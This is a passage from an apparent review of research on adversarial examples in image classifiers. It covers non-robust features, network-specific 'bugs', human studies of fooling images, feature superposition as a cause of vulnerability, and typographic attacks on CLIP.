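Here f is the network under attack, y is the correct label, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the average keeps the other ten predicting the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, using the next class in the list as each picture's target.

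| | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| It produces the same wrong label in a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelling, the new network gives clean pictures the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelling, it gives clean pictures the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last row shows how often the new network followed the visible content of its training pictures. With Nakkiran's perturbations it did so most of the time and learned almost nothing else, so those perturbations contained no pattern that helps to recognise real photographs. Visible content also had some influence with the usual perturbations. The network followed it more often than it followed the perturbations in this test (40.4% against 23.7%), but less often when Nakkiran limited the perturbations by Euclidean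 size instead of by the change to each pixel (27.3% against 33.2%).

Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet18 had learned the labels of 10,000 pictures almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer for nearly every test picture. Nakkiran argues that a network can fit the wrong labels only if its output changes sharply over small distances. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

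Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's defects will not eliminate all adversarial examples.

How common each kind is depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they work without adding or removing features of the data. To find these bugs, they train four more networks like the one under attack and average their outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original picture and the altered one, then divide by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the average moves as far as it typically does between, say, a picture of a real dog and one of a real cat. A score near 0 means that it hardly moves, so the error is specific to the attacked network. The table gives the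 results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

| Largest change per pixel | Network's accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations mostly exploited bugs, while larger ones almost always changed features that the other networks also used. Crawford and colleagues think of this as a continuum, and some pictures fall in between.

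Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made bugs with Nakkiran's method, then applied the slight crops, rotations, flips and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the bugs, but kept the wrong label for 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples changed in the same way. Relabelling and retraining gave accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets with ordinary adversarial examples, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with bugs.

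The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but reversing features took an average change of 0.013 per pixel with or without it, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

No comparison of inputs can explain a bug, because other networks with the same design and training pictures label the altered picture correctly. The cause must lie in the weights of the network that fails. However, the score might count an effect of the networks' shared design as a feature of the data, because it counts any pattern that several networks of one design respond to.

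### Brittle patterns in unaltered pictures

If non-robust features help to classify ordinary pictures, they should also affect accuracy when nobody is attacking the network. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images. The new networks beat guessing on all five, scoring 59.24% on tissue slides (against 11% for guessing) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (against 50%). Because the targets were random, faint visible cues like those Goh measured may account for part of this accuracy.

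They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar changes.

| Images | Network | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarially trained | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
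| Retinal scans | Adversarially trained | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks did better on clean images and much worse on degraded ones. For degraded chest X-rays, however, adversarial training did not give the best results. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on where a hospital will use the network. The images were only 32×32 pixels, and the damage was artificial, so scans from a different hospital might give different results.

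Non-robust features can also mislead a network on clean pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 photographs, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in those 2,140 photographs, fine patterns that people do not notice pointed the ordinary network to the wrong class.

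They removed the fine detail from these photographs with a filter, and the ordinary network then classified 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter caused errors on about 15% of the photographs that both networks had originally classified correctly. The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so any disturbance that changed its labels could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the group and added 873 new ones, which suggests that many were borderline cases. The ordinary network's average confidence on the group was only 0.517, so these are mostly not near-certain errors.

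Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail from the misclassified photographs into others that both networks had labelled correctly. The altered photographs received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. If the detail alone had looked like the wrong class to the network, it should have caused more errors. Its effect seems to depend on how it lines up with the rest of the photograph. Different architectures also misclassified mostly different photographs. Invisible resemblance to the wrong class is therefore at best part of the explanation for these errors.

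### Artefacts that still predict

The debate over non-robust features tends to treat them either as noise that a network has mistaken for a pattern or as real properties of the things pictured. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) suggests that some are instead artefacts, meaning patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the method used to record or process it. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of a camera. It is not part of the scene, but it carries reliable information about the position and brightness of the light source.

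Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network comes from signal processing. Engineers can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't eliminate it. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In the journal version, Buckner applies this to heart recordings. The overshoot may help someone measure heart rate, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

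A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Artefacts can also predict outcomes accurately, so the relabelling experiment cannot show whether a pattern is an artefact. Buckner recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, which would also address the blind spot in Crawford and colleagues' score. Another test is to change the pattern in the world. If the outcome it predicts also changes, the pattern is unlikely to be a mere artefact.

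Whether a network is wrong to follow an artefact depends on what people use the network for. Following the fine patterns in the tissue slides raises accuracy as long as new slides look like the old ones, but it is a mistake once the images get worse. Buckner goes further and argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial example really depicts, because somebody constructed it artificially. This seems too strong for perturbed photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, and the network then called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That is the wrong answer for anyone who wants to know which animal was in front of the camera, even if the pixels now contain a pattern that usually comes with gibbons.

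## Whether people can see the resemblance the network acts on

If a picture gets a wrong label because it visibly resembles pictures with that label, people should be able to guess the label by looking at the picture. Psychologists have tested this with fooling images and adversarial perturbations. People often guess better than chance, but researchers disagree about how much better, and accuracy depends heavily on which other labels people can choose from.

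### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine names the objects in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. People then saw images that had produced such answers and picked the label they thought the machine had given. The choice was forced, meaning they had to pick one of the labels on the screen even if none seemed right.

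Most of the eight experiments had about 200 participants. The first used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Each image appeared with AlexNet's label and a foil, which was a label drawn at random from those of the other images. For example, AlexNet called a round golden blob a bagel, and the foil might be "pinwheel". People chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 images.

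Someone could prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" just because bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the alternative was the network's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". People tended to prefer the network's first choice for 71% of the images, down from 94% in the first experiment. In a third experiment, all 48 labels appeared at once, and 88% of people matched the network more often than chance. When another group was asked what each image was, with no mention of a machine, 90% did so.

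That last version partly answers an objection in *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), which argues that working out what misled a machine is different from processing images the way the machine does. The difference matters less for an input-similarity explanation, which requires only a resemblance that people can find.

### Counting people and measuring agreement

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data from all eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. They calculated how often people agreed with the network on average, whereas Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many people beat chance.

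| Images | Choices | People above chance | Mean agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | 2, random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 2, network's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
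| Perturbed digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2, random foil | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture | 2, random foil | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would put 45% of blindfolded people above chance, since about 26% would match at least twice and 37% exactly once. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half of the images.

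The observed 88% is still far above 45%, so people were not just guessing. But a count of people who beat chance does not measure how often each of them agreed with the network. In the experiment with perturbed digits, each person judged 100 digits, and guessing would give about 11 matches. If everyone had a 16% chance of matching the network on each digit, about 89% of people would get 12 or more matches, which is the share that Zhou and Firestone found. With 1,000 digits and the same rate of matching, nearly everyone would beat chance while disagreeing with the network 84% of the time.

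Firestone defended the count in a signed review, which eLife published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. His example is a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong, however little each person lost. An average could mislead, because a few people might lose a lot while most gain a little. Nguyen and colleagues had called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Firestone says the experiments set out to refute this. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues accept that their findings are consistent with the modest conclusion that the images are not totally unrecognizable, but note that the 2019 paper also described the agreement as "surprisingly universal".

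Both measures refute the claim that the images are totally unrecognizable. But the degree of agreement matters more for explaining a network's errors. People choose the network's label for about five images in 48, one of them by chance, so visible likeness leaves most of the labels unexplained.

Agreement also varied widely between images. People usually agreed with the network about a fooling image labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chainlink fence. Dujmović and colleagues report that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Firestone's review reports only nine below chance, so the 21 probably include images where agreement was above chance, but not significantly so. For at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common answer was not the network's label. But Zhou and Firestone found that the network's label was among people's five most common answers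 for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

### Foils that share the visible cue

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out labels. They chose ten of the 48 images, each of which a network had labelled with over 99% confidence. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it a volcano.

One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three labels drawn at random from the set of 48. Another 100 chose between the network's label and three labels that shared a visible cue with the image. For the orange curve, the options were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they shared the cue. Guessing would give 25%.

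In the review, Firestone points out that 28.5% is still significantly above chance. Firestone also objects that the researchers picked the foils by looking at the images, so other people unsurprisingly found those foils plausible. This objection is fair if the question is whether the images are recognizable at all. But the network also had "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" among its 1,000 labels and still chose "volcano" with near certainty, so explaining its answer requires explaining why it rejected the others.

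Dujmović and colleagues later chose foils less subjectively. They selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, asked 20 people to suggest labels for each image, and used the suggestions to choose the foils. A new group of people agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were based on the suggestions. Guessing would have given 25% agreement, so in the second case people must have seen more resemblance to the other labels.

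Zhou and Firestone conjecture that an adversarial image will tend to look like its target class to people if the change is visible, it works reliably on several networks, and the attacked network is as accurate as people on ordinary images. The above-chance agreement with random foils fits this conjecture. The result with suggested foils also shows that an image can look somewhat like its target and still look more like something else.

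### One label, different appearances

Nguyen and colleagues evolved several fooling images for each label. If a network gives these images the same label because of a likeness that people can see, people should see it in all of them. Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people five images for each of ten labels and asked which looked most and least like the named object. They then showed 200 other people either the best or the worst image for each label, half in each group, with randomly chosen labels as the wrong options. Agreement with the network's label was well above the 25% expected from guessing for the best images and significantly below it for the worst.

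Some difference was inevitable because the first group had selected the images for it. Firestone's review also notes that Zhou and Firestone had predicted such a mixture. The network's equal confidence about both sets is more informative. If it had relied on the likeness that people saw, it would probably have been less confident about the worst penguin than about the best one. This argument is limited because the network gave both sets more than 99% confidence, and differences between logits can be hard to see when probabilities are so close to 1.

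Agreement also varied with the kind of image. Dujmović and colleagues asked 198 people to choose among ten labels for images that had fooled either ImageNet or MNIST networks. People agreed with the network on 26% of the ImageNet images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. For the MNIST images, agreement was slightly above chance when the images had regular patterns and at chance when they looked like noise.

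In another experiment, they made static-like images by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18 until the network was over 99% confident. People saw three of these images beside five photographs of a real object, and had to pick the one the network had labelled as that object. People did no better than guessing overall, and agreement with the network was not significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's static, which came from an evolutionary search, had produced 29.0% agreement against 12.5% for guessing. They noticed that each of those images had a small object-like shape, often near the centre. Images that look like static can therefore differ in whether they contain anything people can use.

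### Limits on eyes and answers

People might perceive the same patterns as a network and still give different answers. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at objects that seem to float unsupported, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

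Firestone argues that similar limits can distort comparisons between people and networks. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person looks at a screen with eyes that blur fine detail. Some perturbations are too small to change the colours on an ordinary display. A person may also be free to describe a fooling image as, say, grey bars on a swirling background, but a network has to pick a label from its list. If people had to do the same, they might confidently choose "crossword puzzle" as the best option without believing that the image showed one. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. A standard classifier cannot express this difference.

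Dujmović and colleagues doubt that people disagree with networks mainly because they cannot see fine detail. The same search produced some images that people matched to their labels and others that they did not, and there is no reason to think that only the unmatched images depend on invisible detail. Networks also make mistakes after changes of colour or pose that people can see clearly. Firestone accepts the argument for patterned fooling images but not for static, where fine detail may matter. Vocabulary could also lower agreement. Firestone suspects that some people rejected "lesser panda" for one image because they did not know it is another name for the red panda.

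Forced choices can also make recognition look better than it is. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with a "Cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses. Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues offered this option, so their results include both recognition and lucky guesses.

Firestone's main evidence about eyesight comes from *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), who designed perturbations to fool networks that received images through a model of the human retina. When they altered a picture of a cat to make networks label it a dog, it gained features that looked doglike to people as well. People who saw such pictures very briefly made more mistakes, but according to Dujmović and colleagues, their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

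### Perturbations that people barely notice

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda photograph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for a weaker effect. When people name the object in an altered photograph, its original content almost completely determines their answer, so the researchers removed that influence by comparing two versions of the same photograph. Their clearest experiment worked as follows:

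1. They took a photograph, such as one of an omelette, and made two altered copies. They perturbed one so that networks would label it "cat" and the other so that networks would label it "truck".
2. They showed people both copies side by side for as long as they wanted.
3. In some blocks of trials, they asked which copy looked more like a cat. In others, they asked which looked more like a truck.

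Both copies obviously show an omelette, so neither answer conflicts with the original content. Asking two questions about the same pair also rules out a preference for the sharper or less distorted copy, because a person with that preference would choose the same copy both times.

The experiment had 389 participants and used perturbations of four sizes, which changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Averaged over all sizes, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured about 56% of the time. At the smallest size, they chose it 52% of the time, which was still reliably above 50%. People would reach 52% if the perturbation decided their answer in 4% of trials and they guessed in the rest. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

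Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The perturbation therefore influenced their choices even though they could not point to a resemblance. People who were shown single altered pictures and asked to name the object made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels.

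In another experiment, the researchers compared a perturbed photograph with a control copy that had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and overall statistics but breaks its alignment with the photograph. People still favoured the unflipped version, on average about 6 percentage points above chance. Across the paired experiments, pictures that had a stronger effect on a separate network also tended to have a stronger effect on people, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

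Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This supports the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that some adversarial perturbations contain real patterns of the target class. When asked which perturbed copy looked more like the target class, people also chose copies made with transformers over those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to favour copies with stronger edges, so faint traces of shape may explain some of the influence on people.

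There appears to be no direct replication of these experiments, but related work has found larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that could strongly disrupt people's judgments or steer them towards a chosen category. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Robust networks thus seem to rely more on patterns that people can see. However, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that four robust networks predicted people's choices only about as well as chance on images designed to make these networks disagree with another robust network.

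### From a group of labels to one

These results make sense if a visible cue often narrows the possible labels to a group. Suppose a cue fits m of the labels on the screen and people choose among those m at random. If the network's label is one of them, people will match it 1/m of the time. When all four labels fit an orange curve, people would match it 25% of the time, close to the observed 28.5%. The 49.8% agreement with random foils is about what we would expect if two of the four labels fit. With 48 labels, 10% agreement corresponds to about ten that fit. These are averages, and individual images range from the chainlink fence, which fits almost no label but its own, to static, which could fit any of them.

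Visible resemblance can therefore explain why a network labeled the orange curve a volcano rather than a computer keyboard, but not why it chose "volcano" over "lighter". Goodman's objection applies here too, because an explanation that mentions only the curve would have sounded just as convincing if the network had output "lighter".

The cue also does not explain why the network's confidence was over 99%. As in the exemplar model, an output rule can turn a modest advantage in similarity into near certainty. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that applying softmax to a group of people's votes could produce high confidence even if they often disagreed. But this explanation requires the network's label to already have some advantage. In people's answers, it had only a slight advantage when the researchers chose foils that shared the cue, and they favoured other labels when the foils were labels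 that people had suggested.

The network may separate "volcano" from "lighter" by a pattern that people do not see, or it may give unusual weight to a feature they do see. People's guesses cannot show which, because in both cases the visible likeness fits several labels and the network outputs only one.

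## Explaining errors by interference between internal features

Adversarial bugs fool only one network and come from that network's weights. The most developed account of what goes wrong inside a network is that its internal features interfere with each other. Networks seem to store more features of their inputs than their layers have dimensions, so activating some features can partly activate others that are absent from the input.

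### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space. Many researchers assume that a network stores a property such as "has fur" as a direction in this space, and they call the stored property a feature. Ilyas and colleagues use the word differently, to mean a pattern in the data.

Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and activation aᵢ. The layer's activations are then

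h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

To find out how active feature j is, later layers can multiply h by vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the unwanted contribution of other features. Each one contributes its activation times its overlap with feature j, vⱼ·vᵢ, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If a layer stores more than d features, some must overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations.

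Interference normally does little harm because most features are inactive for any one picture. Suppose fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If a picture activates three of them by 0.3 each, the target rises by 3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a constant of −0.1 in the next layer cancels that. An attacker can instead raise all fifty by 0.05. Each change adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.25, more than the constant can cancel. If half the features went down instead of up, the total would be zero. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that the small changes add up over features instead of pixels.

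An older experiment found a pattern that resembles interference. For *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made 500,000 adversarial images and recorded which ones activated each neuron. One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. It also responded to pictures of other things that had been altered so that the network labelled them as birds, but not to altered pictures of birds. Interference could produce this result, but so could a non-robust feature of birds hidden in the perturbation.

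### A hundred features in twenty units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough that they could measure superposition exactly. Each network had to compress 100 numbers, one per feature, into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. The researchers controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. When features are rarely active together, their overlap adds little error, and the network stores more than 20 of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data ranging from every feature always active to each feature active a tenth of the time. They then perturbed the inputs by 10% of their average size to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

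Vulnerability increased with the number of features per hidden unit, and for one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This comparison does not isolate superposition, because changing the sparsity also changes the data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network harder to attack.

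They also tested the reverse direction by training networks adversarially with sparsity held fixed. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per unit. In one pair they compared closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

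Nobody can count the features of a real image network directly, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. They compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and found that the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately from the same number of features.

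Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation for this. One possible alternative is that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features. The network would then have fewer features to store, which would reduce superposition, but it might be robust because those features are gone rather than because the remaining ones overlap less.

The autoencoders also showed that adversarial examples made in many small steps activated about 351 features in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for clean photographs. We would expect this if an attack works by nudging many features at once, but examples made with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

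Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it made the network more robust. They could only make the network more robust and check whether superposition decreased. Their results therefore don't show how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

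Stevinson and colleagues used a small classification task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains a group of numbers for every class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. One linear layer compresses the input into fewer hidden units than there are classes, so the class directions have to overlap. A second linear layer turns the hidden units into logits. After each perturbation, the researchers could recalculate the sums to check that the correct label had not changed.

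The best attack from the correct class s to a wrong class t follows in four steps:

1. A perturbation δ changes the hidden activations by Wδ, where W contains the first layer's weights.
2. The logit of class c is w_c·h, where w_c is that class's direction. The gap between the logits of t and s therefore changes by (w_t − w_s)·Wδ.
3. Among perturbations of a given Euclidean size, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).
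4. Each input should therefore change in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the hidden activations.

An example network has three classes, one input for each class, and two hidden units. The inputs move the hidden activations along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and the logits use the same three directions. Inputs of 0.45, 0.50 and 0 give logits of 0.45, 0.50 and −0.04, so the network correctly chooses the second class. Raising the third input to 0.05 changes the logits to 0.49, 0.46 and 0.01. The network now chooses the first class, although the second input is still the largest and the first has not changed. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), the same change would raise the first two logits equally, so the gap between them would stay the same.

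Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted perturbations with those that a standard gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 hidden units, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 units, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units. Some of this agreement is expected, because the attack follows the network's gradient, which in a linear network is a combination of the same weights and class directions. In the largest network, perturbations from an attack that did not use gradients had a similarity of 0.55 to the predicted ones.

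The experiments that changed the amount of overlap are better evidence. When there were as many hidden units as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With more classes than units, accuracy under attack fell quickly:

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
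| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone cannot explain this, because a network with eight classes in two units scored 11.1% and one with ten classes in five units scored 87.2%. In another test, when the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

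### Why an attack on one network fools another

The overlaps also affect whether an attack transfers between networks. If two networks' internal directions differ only by a rotation, their overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, compared their overlaps, and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others.

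| Inputs for different classes are active | Similarity of the overlaps (6 classes, 2 units) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Together with their neighbours in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

According to the researchers, training reduces interference between features that are often active together. With paired inputs, for example, the two features in a pair end up at right angles. If the inputs are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one a network learns. When inputs are strongly correlated, very few arrangements work well, so separately trained networks end up with nearly the same overlaps and the same weaknesses.

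The training data influence which internal features overlap, and the overlaps determine which small changes to an input will alter the label. When a network is trained with independent inputs, attacks on it resemble Nakkiran's bugs, which hardly ever worked on a second network. Attacks on networks trained with strongly correlated inputs transfer as well as perturbations that contain real patterns of the wrong class.

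The experiment does not rule out shared non-robust features as a cause of transfer. When inputs for two classes tend to be active together, one class's inputs may also help predict the other's label, so the perturbation could contain a useful pattern. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain why networks learn from relabelled adversarial examples, because the perturbations would activate combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

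The two accounts also differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues hold that brittleness depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, but brittle in one where it overlaps them.

### Tests on vision transformers

To test this on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made one network label a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the correct and target classes, whose logits must change for an attack to work. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that change each pixel by at most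 2/255.

| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The predictions were best in the narrowest networks. Narrowness itself explains part of that success, because two units allow few ways to move a picture from "truck" to "car", and most of them shift the other logits similarly. But predictions also improved without a narrow layer. In an ordinary transformer, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the model mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

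The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory. Average overlap fell by four-fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest, and clean accuracy rose by more than 30 points, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose along with clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that low capacity alone does not explain the networks' vulnerability to attack. But the same figures suggest that most of this vulnerability does not come from overlap between class directions. It may come from overlap between features in earlier layers, but those features have no known labels and are much harder to measure.

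The shared geometry also disappeared in one realistic case, when the researchers took a transformer already trained on millions of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer. The transformer made almost no errors, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had arranged their classes in similar ways, with "cat" close to "dog", apparently because the same classes were hard for all of them to tell apart. If attacks still transfer between these more accurate networks, similar class directions cannot be the reason.

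### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. It is sufficient in their small networks, which are accurate on ordinary inputs but become vulnerable once the class directions have to overlap. Gorton and Lewis found that storing features in opposite pairs made networks less vulnerable than the general trend, which suggests that the harm depends on how the features are arranged.

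Simpler classifiers show that superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It has no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet perturbations made it misclassify almost every digit. Nakkiran's network for black and white pictures is probably another example, because its vulnerability seems to come from memorising wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis still take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause in practice. Testing this would require a way to reduce superposition in a large network without changing much else.

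### An apple labelled "iPod"

Internal features can also cause errors when one feature responds to two kinds of input. The best-known case involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of written labels and chooses the best match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put handwritten notes on household objects. When they put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they printed the same word eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a confidence of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

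Similarity to the training data explains this error fairly well. Pictures that contain the word "iPod" presumably often have captions about iPods, and the apple shares an easily named feature with those pictures, the word itself. The choice of labels also matters, since such errors are much less common when the labels allow for an apple with a piece of paper on it.

Goh and colleagues then examined individual neurons near the end of CLIP's image network. Many responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One that responded to piggy banks also responded to dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that activating this neuron with the text "$$$" could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. The researchers found several such attacks by searching for neurons that were sensitive to text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives success rates on 1,000 photographs.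 The text "trash" produced the label "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

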